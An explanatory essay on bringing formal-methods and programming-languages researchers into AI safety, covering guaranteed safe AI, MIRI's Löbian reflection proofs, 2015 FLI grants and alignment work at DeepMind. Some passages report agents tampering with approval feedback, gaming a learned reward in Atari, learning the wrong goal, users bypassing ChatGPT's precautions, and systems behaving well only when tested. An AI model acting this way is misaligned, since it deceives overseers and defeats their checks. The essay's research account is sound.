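# Recruiting formal methods and programming-languages researchers into AI safety

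## Who formal methods researchers are and why AI safety wants them

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking software and hardware. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recounts how engineers have long relied on them where a fault can kill someone, such as in flight controllers and medical devices. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and some of its funders and career advisers want people trained in formal methods to join it. Developers check AI systems mainly by testing them, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try, while a proof covers every case. Specialists disagree sharply about whether such a proof is possible for a powerful AI system.

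### What the specialists do

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Much of this work is automated. A model checker, for example, is a program that explores every state a mathematical model of the system can reach and flags any that break the specification. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) surveyed 181 papers and counted 130 uses of model checking.

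Type theorists study formal systems that classify programs and proofs. Most programmers know the simplest product of this research, the check that stops a program from adding a number to a piece of text. In richer systems, a type can express a full specification. Type theory is also the basis of many proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL4. People or AI systems write proofs in these programs, and a small trusted core checks them.

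Proof engineering, the work of building and maintaining large machine-checked proofs, has become its own specialty, and it is slow. *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a 2021 post from the effective altruism community, gives seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code, as the largest verified project its author had heard of. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software in production to the expert effort each project required.

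### A sorting function and its proof

Insertion sort is a simple way to put a list in order. The program takes the items one at a time and places each where it belongs among those it has already sorted. To verify it, someone first has to write down what "correct" means. The textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* uses two conditions: the output is in order, and the output is a permutation of the input, meaning the same items in a possibly different arrangement. In symbols, for every list *l*:

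sorted(sort(*l*)) and Permutation(*l*, sort(*l*))

Neither condition is enough alone. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies "in order", since an empty list has nothing out of place. A function that returns its input unchanged satisfies "permutation".

A tester would run the program on [3, 1, 2], check that it returns [1, 2, 3], and try some more lists. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and lists can be longer than ten. The proof covers every list by induction on length. Its key lemma is that inserting an item into an ordered list leaves an ordered list. An empty list is in order. If the program sorts every list of length *n* correctly, it sorts a list of length *n* + 1 by sorting *n* of the items and inserting the remaining one, which keeps the list in order by the lemma. A parallel argument proves the other half, that the output is a permutation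 of the input, because insertion adds the one item and loses none.

Type theory offers another way to do the same job. Frade's 2025/26 lecture *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq* gives the sorting function a type that contains its specification. For any list *l*, the function must return a second list and a proof that this list is sorted and is a permutation of *l*. A programmer cannot finish writing the function without supplying the proof.

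Formal verification can find errors even in programs that people are sure are correct, as it did with TimSort. Tim Peters wrote this sorting routine for Python in 2002, and it later became the default in Java and Android. De Gouw and de Boer put the number of machines and cloud services that use it well into the billions. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) describes how de Gouw and his co-authors tried to prove the Java version correct with a verification tool called KeY and found an error that makes it crash. *Java bug fixed*, published by CWI, the Dutch institute where de Gouw worked, reports that programmers had known of the bug since 2013 but had never properly resolved it.

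This crash would have been hard to find by testing, because the smallest input that triggers it reportedly has 67,108,864 items. That figure comes from a post by dj3500 on the programming forum Codeforces, which is not a strong source. The researchers fixed the routine and proved that the new version is free of this particular crash, though they had set out to prove it fully correct. Schmitt and Ulbrich proved Java's other library sort correct in *Proving JDK’s Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, and in doing so found that a claim about the algorithm in the source code's annotations was false.

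No proof can supply the specification itself. Princeton's *Insertion Sort*, a course version of the textbook chapter, warns students that "you can't prove that you have the right specification", so it defines "in order" in two independent ways and checks one definition against the other. This is fairly easy for sorting, but nobody has a comparable definition of "harmless".

### What a guarantee for an AI system would need

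*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how this kind of proof might extend to AI. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the verification specialists Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. The paper describes research known as guaranteed safe AI, or the provable safety agenda, which aims to build quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems from three parts.

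- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world outside it.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The sorting example had a specification and a verifier but barely needed a world model, because whether a sort is correct depends only on its input and output. Harm depends on what an output does in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only a system's outputs, not their effects.

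They argue against relying on tests partly because OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They also worry that a system could recognise a test environment and behave well only there.

Two of their examples show how much the difficulty varies. In the first, a language model translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the two programs are equivalent and that the new one lacks certain classes of security vulnerability, and the world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and attacker capabilities. A programming-languages researcher would find this familiar. In the second, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen, and the world model has to capture how molecular structure relates to disease. Most of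 that work is biology, which skill with a proof assistant cannot replace.

The three parts require different experts. World models need domain scientists and experts in probabilistic programming, the branch of programming-languages research in which programs describe uncertain processes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write these programs and human experts could audit them.

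Writing safety specifications requires people who can express informal requirements in logic. A standard tool is temporal logic, a language for stating what must always or never happen, and engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write specifications. It is harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world.

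The verifier uses proof assistants, model checkers and automated provers, and it is the closest match to what most recruits already do. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for a person to read and check) and counts only the top three levels as strong. Level 8 requires a tool that can measure how much of the possible input space it has not yet covered, and level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. Automated red-teaming, which many people would call rigorous, is at levels 4 and 5.

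Even a level 9 proof depends on the accuracy of its world model. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, the bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. A proof about a long-running system therefore gives little assurance unless the world model is extremely accurate.

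Dalrymple and colleagues concede that strong guarantees currently take "highly specialised cognitive labour" even for simple properties of software, and they propose training AI systems to do much of it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that few software engineers could ever use verification tools, and that AI coding agents may now spread them at lower cost. If that is right, the scarce skill will be deciding what to prove, and recruiting people who are good at finding proofs will matter less than recruiting people who can tell a sound specification from one that only looks sound.

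### How far apart the two fields stood

Before 2025 the two communities had little to do with each other. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, reported that fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to mathematical proof or similar formal methods. He wrote this for ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which went on to fund a programme in the area. He also counted about 3 papers on formal methods in AI in 2018 and about 30 in 2023, while AI and machine learning as a whole had passed 5,000 papers a year. These figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because Dalrymple lists neither the keywords nor the conferences, and he was arguing that the area was under-explored, which ARIA requires of anything it funds.

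In *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers*, Gros, Devanbu and Yu (2023) used citations to test whether people who study software were reading about AI safety. They picked 44 foundational works on the safety of AI that matches or exceeds human ability, and counted papers from 2012 to March 2023 that cited at least one of them. The shares in the last column are calculated from their counts.

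| Field (conferences) | Papers citing a foundational safety work | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, KDD) | 225 | 24,731 | 0.91% |
| General AI (AAAI, IJCAI) | 87 | 17,906 | 0.49% |
| Language processing (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL) | 40 | 15,561 | 0.26% |
| Computer vision (CVPR, ECCV, ICCV) | 17 | 21,192 | 0.08% |
| Software engineering (ICSE, FSE, ASE, ISSTA) | 4 | 7,744 | 0.05% |
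| Programming languages (PLDI, POPL, ICFP, OOPSLA) | 0 | 1,550 | 0% |

One of the four software engineering papers had appeared in a journal, so the correct count is three. These researchers were paying attention to AI more generally. Gros and colleagues estimate that 33% of papers at the same software engineering conferences in 2022 mentioned AI or machine learning in the title or abstract, up from 4% in 2012.

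None of the 1,550 programming-languages papers cited any of the 44 works. At the rate of the machine learning conferences, about fourteen would have; at the rate of computer vision, about one. Programming-languages researchers were thus far from the centre of the discussion, though perhaps no further than people who work on image recognition. The table also omits the specialist verification conferences, such as Computer Aided Verification, where the TimSort paper appeared. And Gros and colleagues note that plenty of work on robustness or interpretability is motivated by safety but cites none of the 44 works.

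Nobody appears to have repeated either count since. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) selected 34 articles published since 2020, but its subject is narrower than Dalrymple's. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) shows five leading AI conferences growing tenfold, from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. Formal methods in AI grew tenfold in five years on Dalrymple's chart, but from a very small base. By 2025, guaranteed safe AI was one of dozens of entries in Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety, with ARIA, LawZero, Atlas Computing and the Beneficial AI Foundation among the organizations behind it.

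### Two questions about recruitment

The counterfactual value of a recruit is the difference between what happens with the recruitment and what would have happened without it. A verification expert adds less than their work suggests if they would have moved into AI safety a year later on their own, or if an equally good colleague would have filled their place.

In June 2020, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, suggested formal verification expertise as a promising career path, partly for its possible use in AI safety. *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* replied in 2021, questioning whether the field needs altruists at all. The post argues that if strict regulation requires verified AI, companies will pay for verification and people who want money or status will supply it, while without regulation, experts will have little leverage whatever their motives. Altruists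 might still matter if regulation falls between these extremes, by drafting standards or building tools that the market neglects.

The other question is whether the skills are useful if full guarantees turn out to be unattainable. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete symbolic rules to reason from. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the world models that some proposals require are "wildly past the state of the art". *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds a logical limit: individual cases can contain more information than any fixed formal system can certify, regardless of computing power.

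Dalrymple and colleagues reply that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well. That seems right, but a model buried in a neural network is very different from one that an expert can audit. One of the paper's co-authors later replied to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*), attributing some of the criticism to misreadings and granting that the rest reflects genuine disagreement and empirical uncertainty.

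Even if the doubters are right, there are many opportunities for skill transfer, meaning the use of formal methods training in safety work that does not aim to prove a whole system safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, but it still calls for proofs about AI-written code and about the software that contains an AI system. *AI Security Priorities* proposes having engineers prove that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that limits on data export hold. These specifications are much closer to the one for sorting than to a definition of harm, and a verification researcher could start on them without first settling what general AI will be like.

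## Early recruits at MIRI and in the 2015 Future of Life grants

Verification researchers first got AI safety money through a program that covered much more than verification. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, and Elon Musk pledged $10 million for it. According to Communications of the ACM, FLI requested proposals for "making AI more robust and/or beneficial", as opposed to more capable. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that nearly 300 applicants competed and that the 37 winning teams were to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

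At least three of the winners were verification specialists.

| Grantee | Project | Recommended grant |
|---|---|---|
| André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems | $200,000 |
| Alex Aiken, Stanford | Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems | $100,813 |
| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning | $36,750 |

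Their grants come to about 5% of the total. Moshe Vardi, a leading figure in model checking, also won $69,000, but for a project on AI and the future of work.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*, Aiken argues that AI software depends on advanced mathematics and often seems to keep working even when programmers implement the mathematics incorrectly. A bug in a program that estimates probabilities may only make the estimates slightly worse, which testers could easily miss, whereas a bug in a sorting routine visibly leaves a list out of order. He proposed to write several standard estimation algorithms and prove each one correct, using the laws of probability as the specification instead of having to invent a definition of "safe".

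Platzer received the largest of the three grants, according to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016). He verifies cyber-physical systems, in which a computer controls something that moves, such as a car or an aircraft. The world model for such a system is largely physics, and engineers already have the equations. Researchers had used his tool, KeYmaera, to analyse the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, but the analysis took a lot of work. The grant was meant to reduce that effort for systems that contain AI.

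Platzer kept working on AI. *Safe AI for CPS*, by Fulton and Platzer, reviews methods for verifying autonomous systems that use machine learning. Nathan Fulton was Platzer's doctoral student, and *Platzer CV* lists Fulton's 2018 thesis on "verifiably safe autonomy" and his next job at the MIT-IBM AI Lab. But the grant did not lead Platzer to a new subject. He was already asking how people can trust a computer to control physical processes in MIRI's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), a year before Musk's pledge, and Kamburjan's *On The Relationship of AI And Programs* (2023) describes Platzer's research in almost the same words. FLI paid an established researcher to extend his programme to a new kind of system, which is useful but a weak form of recruitment.

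Kumar, who was still a doctoral student and got the smallest grant, is the one who clearly changed fields.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for its successor

Kumar's project came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Kumar was a research associate there. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), by Revathi Kumar of FLI, describes the problem the project addressed. A safe AI system that can improve itself by rewriting its own code should make a change only if it has established that the modified version will take only safe actions. Because the new version may be more capable and do things the old one could not have predicted, the system cannot check those actions one by one and has to rely on a general argument.

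Suppose the system acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same T. To approve the successor, it needs to prove the following for every action *a*:

if T proves Safe(*a*), then Safe(*a*)

This means only that T's proofs are reliable, but a system that could prove it for every action would have a worthless safety check. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T can prove "if T proves C, then C", then T can already prove C. The system could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

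*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) explains that the proof uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, defined as "if T proves Ψ, then C". Suppose T proves Ψ. Then T can also prove that it proves Ψ, and from these two facts it proves C. By assumption, if T proves C, then C is true. So if T proves Ψ, then C, which is Ψ itself. T can carry out this whole argument, so it proves Ψ, and C follows.

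A successor can avoid the problem by using a weaker formal system than its predecessor. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) with showing that, in a long line of successors, each must then reason in a weaker system than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses alternatives with smaller drawbacks, such as letting the successor prove theorems but never act, or limiting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. It also describes two constructions in which an endless line of agents can each justify activating the next without their deductive power ever falling below a set level.

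All of this existed only on paper. MIRI needed a specialist to find out what would happen when somebody tried to build it in a proof assistant.

### What Fallenstein and Kumar built

Kumar was an unusually good fit because he had worked on CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces preserves the behaviour of the source program. With three colleagues, he had also formalised higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of the HOL4 proof assistant, inside HOL4 itself, and proved that everything provable in this inner copy is true in every model of it. Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, brought the theory of self-modifying agents.

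*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a reflection principle, a theorem of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". It avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by using two copies of the logic. "Provable" means provable in the inner copy, while the conclusion φ is a statement in the outer copy, which makes an assumption that the inner one lacks.

The extra assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining together a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists study such cardinals routinely, though their existence cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If one exists, a universe of sets can be built in the outer logic that gives the inner logic's statements a meaning. Kumar's earlier theorem then implies that anything provable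 in the inner logic is true in that universe. The remaining step was to show that a statement means the same thing inside the universe as outside it.

Most of the work went into this last step. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes almost any HOL term, breaks it into its parts and proves, from the smallest part upwards, that the inner version has the same meaning as the outer one. It has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) says that the hardest part was a problem they had not foreseen from the theory. HOL is polymorphic, meaning that a single definition can apply to many types of object, which made the two versions hard to match. The project was meant to find such problems, since Fallenstein worried that theory alone would give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lay.

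The paper's main example is an operating system that can replace itself with a new version but must never overwrite a certain file. If the replacement mechanism never changes, the designers need reflection only once. The system accepts a new version that comes with a proof of safety, and the reflection principle guarantees that what has been proved is true. If an update can also change the mechanism, each version has to rely on the proofs accepted by the next. The basic principle cannot be repeated for this, because the inner logic lacks the outer one's extra assumption.

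Fallenstein and Kumar's answer, which MIRI calls model polymorphism, is to count. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. Let LCA(*t*) mean, roughly, that there are *t* inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The program then proves, for every version *v*:

if HOL proves "for all *t*, LCA(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, *v*)", then for all *t*, LCA(*t* + 1) implies Safe(*t*, *v*)

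Inferring that a statement is true from a proof of it uses up one cardinal, but a system that has to stay safe for *t* + 1 updates needs a successor that stays safe for only *t*. Each replacement therefore lowers both the number of cardinals and the number of remaining updates by one, so every version can use the same rule. To cover any number of updates, the designers need LCA(*t*) for every *t*, which follows from the stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists.

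The result assumes that a Mahlo cardinal exists, but an AI accident seems unlikely to happen because that assumption is false. A more ordinary problem in applying the result to a real AI system is that somebody still has to define Safe. "This file is never overwritten" is a property of software, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that proofs about an agent acting in the world depend on assumed probabilities about the environment and are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The paper presenting the result also left the self-modifying system itself to future work. Kumar's FLI grant was for the next step, toy agents that reason in this way, and the code repository, *hol-reflection*, credits FLI's programme.

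Theorem-proving researchers were interested in reflection independently of AI safety. Fallenstein and Kumar cite Milawa, an earlier theorem prover that lets users replace its proof checker once they have proved that everything the new one accepts was already provable with the old one. They also cite a review by John Harrison, who found no evidence that this kind of self-reference had ever made an otherwise infeasible proof feasible. MIRI added a reason to care about a long chain of replacements.

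### Kumar at DeepMind

Kumar was still publishing on CakeML in 2019, but by then he was also moving into machine learning. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, he co-authored two well-known pieces of alignment research, neither of which uses a proof assistant.

In 2020, Jonathan Uesato led work on decoupled approval, a way to train AI systems that learn from feedback and can interfere with it. An agent rewarded when a supervisor approves of its actions might learn to tamper with the channel that carries the approval. Under decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, chosen independently. If it tampers with the channel, the false approval goes to whichever action it asked about, so tampering is not systematically rewarded. Uesato and his colleagues proved this for certain kinds of tampering and tested the method in a simulated 3D environment.

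This problem has the same structure as the one in the HOL paper. An operating system that can replace its own proof checker and an agent that can corrupt its own feedback can both alter the mechanism meant to constrain them. Kumar had already spent years studying how far a check can be trusted when the system being checked can change it. He could not reuse his tools, because a neural network has nothing like the HOL terms that his program took apart, and the new work required reinforcement learning (training by reward) and experiments.

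The 2022 work on goal misgeneralization, led by Rohin Shah, bears more directly on formal methods because it shows that an AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its specification is correct. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points. The scoring rule was correct throughout, but during training, following the expert had earned as many points as finding the right order.

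Nobody had proved that the agent met its specification, and a verification researcher would probably say that verifiers exist to provide such proofs. At the time, nobody could produce one for a network of any substantial size, and Kumar spent this part of his career studying what goes wrong without one.

### MIRI's search for Haskell programmers

Kumar joined one project as a specialist, but in 2018 MIRI tried to recruit on a larger scale. Its *2018 Update*, written by several staff members and endorsed by its director, Nate Soares, announced new lines of research that grew out of ideas from Soares, Fallenstein and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The most ambitious aimed to replace gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce error. Soares thought that systems trained by gradient descent would stay too opaque to align, and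 he wanted new foundations designed for transparency.

MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a functional programming language (one whose programs consist of mathematical functions) with a strict type system, and its staff often thought about that code in terms of type theory. MIRI could therefore recruit more widely. According to the update, it had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, but could now use excellent engineers from many backgrounds. Applicants needed no doctorate, machine-learning experience or research record. MIRI promised them clear feedback on questions such as "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?"

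The best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, whose libraries much of the Haskell world depends on. When MIRI (2018) announced his hiring, it also pitched the work to other functional programmers, saying their skills tended to suit it particularly well. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, provided the initial funding.

Kmett, much like Platzer, was free to continue his own work. He was already designing a programming language for writing complex programs with known desirable properties, a project MIRI described as independent of its new directions and outside its core research. According to MIRI, Soares thought the project very ambitious. Kmett split his time between the language and helping the research team grow. Although he was the most prominent programming-languages expert MIRI ever hired, his hiring is therefore weak evidence that its agenda attracted such people.

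The hiring drive nearly met its target. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to add about ten research staff in two years, and MIRI (2019) reported a gain of eight, with a ninth due to start in February. Not all of the recruits came from formal methods. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced James Payor's arrival alongside Kmett's. Payor had studied mathematics and computer science and spent three years at a software startup.

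### How the research ended

By December 2020, Soares had given up on the project as MIRI's main effort. He wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. An engineer who arrived with Kmett had been at MIRI for about two years by then.

Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. A better-run team might succeed with the same recruits if the execution was poor, but hiring more Haskell programmers would not have helped if the theory was wrong. Outsiders cannot tell which it was, because MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default. Its main reasons were that researchers think more freely when they need not worry about publishing something dangerous, and that explaining half-formed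 ideas takes time.

MIRI had expected this policy to make researchers harder to attract and evaluate. It probably also hurt the recruits when the project ended, since they had little to show for their time there. Some staff tried to rescue the research, some turned to other experiments, and others left as MIRI moved "away from lines they were particularly suited for". When an organization hires people for a narrow set of skills and its agenda fails, the best-matched recruits have the least reason to stay. MIRI did not name those who left or say where they went.

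Some of MIRI's staff from these years stayed in AI safety. Buck Shlegeris, who had helped run engineering recruitment, went on to lead Redwood Research, which does safety research on current kinds of AI system. Evan Hubinger, who designed the functional programming language Coconut, moved to Anthropic. But Hubinger's public work at MIRI had mostly concerned how to align systems trained by machine learning, so his later career is weak evidence about the Haskell research. MIRI has since turned towards policy and outreach. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked whether people hired for technical ability could make that change too.

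The work on Löb's theorem by MIRI and others has lasted better. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that do not. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version of the theorem for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to programs that can read each other's source code. One such program cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against a copy of itself, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, which also stops an agent from vouching for its successor, that is enough for the proof to exist, so both programs cooperate.

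## Verification researchers who moved straight to alignment

Ramana Kumar came to alignment research at DeepMind through a project about proofs. Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving, who worked at the same laboratory, moved into alignment directly. Both had a formal background and went on to lead alignment teams, but neither entered the field to build AI systems with proven guarantees. If people like them enter alignment anyway, the provable safety agenda deserves less credit for the people it recruits. Two careers, both successful, cannot show how often this happens.

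### Leike's route from loops to human feedback

Leike, who studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, came to AI safety without being recruited. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he recalls that he was working on software verification in 2012, during his master's degree, when he began reading about AI safety online and wondering what to do with his career.

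His verification research was about termination, which means proving that a program eventually stops. Leike and Heizmann (2015), in *Ranking Templates for Linear Loops*, use this small loop as an example:

```
while q > 0:
    q := q − y
    y := y + 1
```

If *q* starts at 5 and *y* at −2, *q* climbs to 8 before it falls, and the loop stops after seven passes. A proof that it stops from every starting point needs a ranking function, a quantity that drops by at least some fixed amount on each pass but cannot drop forever. *q* doesn't qualify because it can rise, so Leike and Heizmann split the run into two phases. While *y* is below 1, 1 − *y* drops by one on each pass. Once *y* reaches 1, *q* + 1 drops by at least one on each pass. Neither phase can last forever, so the loop stops.

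They developed a way to find such arguments automatically. The user supplies a template, such as "two phases, each with its own linear quantity", and leaves the coefficients blank. The method turns the requirement that the template fit the loop into a constraint, and a solver finds the coefficients. If a ranking function of that shape exists, the method will find it, at least when the variables are rational or real numbers. Termination is undecidable even for programs this simple, so no method can work for every loop.

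Leike soon moved from problems with a complete specification, such as "the loop stops", to problems without one. He did his doctorate in Australia with Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI's calculations cover every computable environment it might be in, so nobody can run it, but researchers can prove things about it. Leike showed that it is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice in its definition. He also worked with MIRI on a variant that can predict other agents of its own kind. He later thought he had got lost in technical details that matter for publishing a paper but are of little use for understanding real systems.

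Jan Leike chose theory because in 2012 nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. After DeepMind's systems learned to play Atari games and Go, he decided that deep reinforcement learning was promising, but there was hardly any theory of it for him to use. He spent six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then joined DeepMind. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that he now found empirical work more valuable and, for him, easier.

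One early project, a collaboration with OpenAI, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A good backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula, so a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward predictor learned to predict these choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot to get high scores from the predictor.

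The reward predictor acts as a specification that nobody had to write, and it can be wrong. In the Atari game Hero, the player earns points for shooting spiders. One agent learned to stand next to a spider, start to fire, then turn away and miss. The predictor scored this as a shot about to hit, so the agent kept doing it. Leike's remedy was for people to keep giving feedback throughout training, so they could correct the predictor whenever the agent found such a loophole.

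Any verification researcher would recognise this failure, in which a system meets its specification but not the intention behind it. Leike's central claim is that judging behaviour is easier than producing it. There is a parallel in his earlier work, where checking a ranking function is easier than finding one. But he did not credit verification with either idea. In 2018 he told Wiblin and Harris that working on MIRI's agenda required something like a doctorate in logic, and that the shortage of machine learning PhDs was much more severe. He had already moved to machine learning himself. 80,000 Hours introduced him in a later interview as OpenAI's head of alignment since 2021, about to co-lead its Superalignment project with Ilya Sutskever.

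### Irving and the theory of debate

Irving continued to use more of his theoretical background. He worked on machine learning for theorem proving before he turned to safety. He lists Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind as his employers before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI and does safety research.

In 2018, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They hoped the judge could follow the argument even when the question was too hard to answer unaided. The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Theorists had shown that a verifier with little computing power can check the claims of a far more powerful prover by making well-chosen queries.

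Irving uses this theory as a rough guide to which training schemes are worth trying. He pairs each scheme with the class of problems it could settle if everyone played perfectly, reasoning that a scheme that can settle a larger class in theory should also give unreliable human judges more help. Debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. But to make its case, the honest debater may need far more computation than any real AI system has.

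### How doubly-efficient debate works

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that avoid this problem. In a doubly efficient debate, the honest debater does not have to work much harder than it would to solve the task alone, and the judge does far less work.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to find the relevant studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Deciding which studies have clear flaws takes human judgement, which the theory treats as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query. People could carry out the whole plan carefully, but doing so for every training example would cost a developer too much.

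In the simplest protocol, human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question. Debater A carries out the plan and writes down every step, debater B points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. B can win only if A made a mistake, by pointing to it. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the plan is.

Real people disagree with each other, so the main protocol uses probabilities. It goes through the plan one step at a time.

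1. A states the probability that a person would answer "yes" at this step, for instance 3/4 that a certain study has a clear flaw.
2. The debaters settle the answer at random, using A's probability. Each contributes a random number, so neither can rig the draw if the other plays fair.
3. B either accepts the step or stops the debate.
4. If B stops it, the judge puts that one question to many human raters. A wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to its stated probability, and otherwise B wins.

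If B never objects, the answer at the last step stands.

Debate uses two debaters because the best-known theorems about checking a single prover are false once the computation includes a black box, or oracle. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors avoid this problem by making the provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to the single prover and develops efficient protocols for computations with an oracle. The use of an oracle is also where debate differs most from formal verification. Nobody has to define "clear methodological flaw", since the judge can ask people about the disputed case.

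### What the theorem promises

Completeness means that when the correct answer is "yes", an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever B does. Soundness means that when the correct answer is "no", an honest B limits A's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Both guarantees hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

When Irving posted the result to a forum for Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether the fractions were marks out of five. Irving replied that they were probabilities of success and only had to exceed 1/2. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises the probability of success. If the honest side wins each of 101 independent debates with probability 3/5, it wins the majority of them about 98% of the time.

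The theorem also needs an assumption about the plan. Suppose a plan ends in "yes" only if 1,000 separate judgements are all "yes", and people would say "yes" to each with probability 0.998. The plan then ends in "yes" about 14% of the time. If A claims a probability of 1 at every step, "yes" becomes certain, even though A has overstated each probability by only 0.2 percentage points. B can object to any step, but the judge would have to ask a very large number of people to detect such a small lie.

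Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the plan is *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most about *K* × δ. In the example, *K* is more than 400. A plan that picked one of the 1,000 judgements at random and returned it would have a *K* of about 1. The number of queries the judge makes grows with *K*², so the protocol saves human effort only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which here is about 32. The protocol is therefore a bad fit for long chains in which every link must hold, and many safety arguments have that form.

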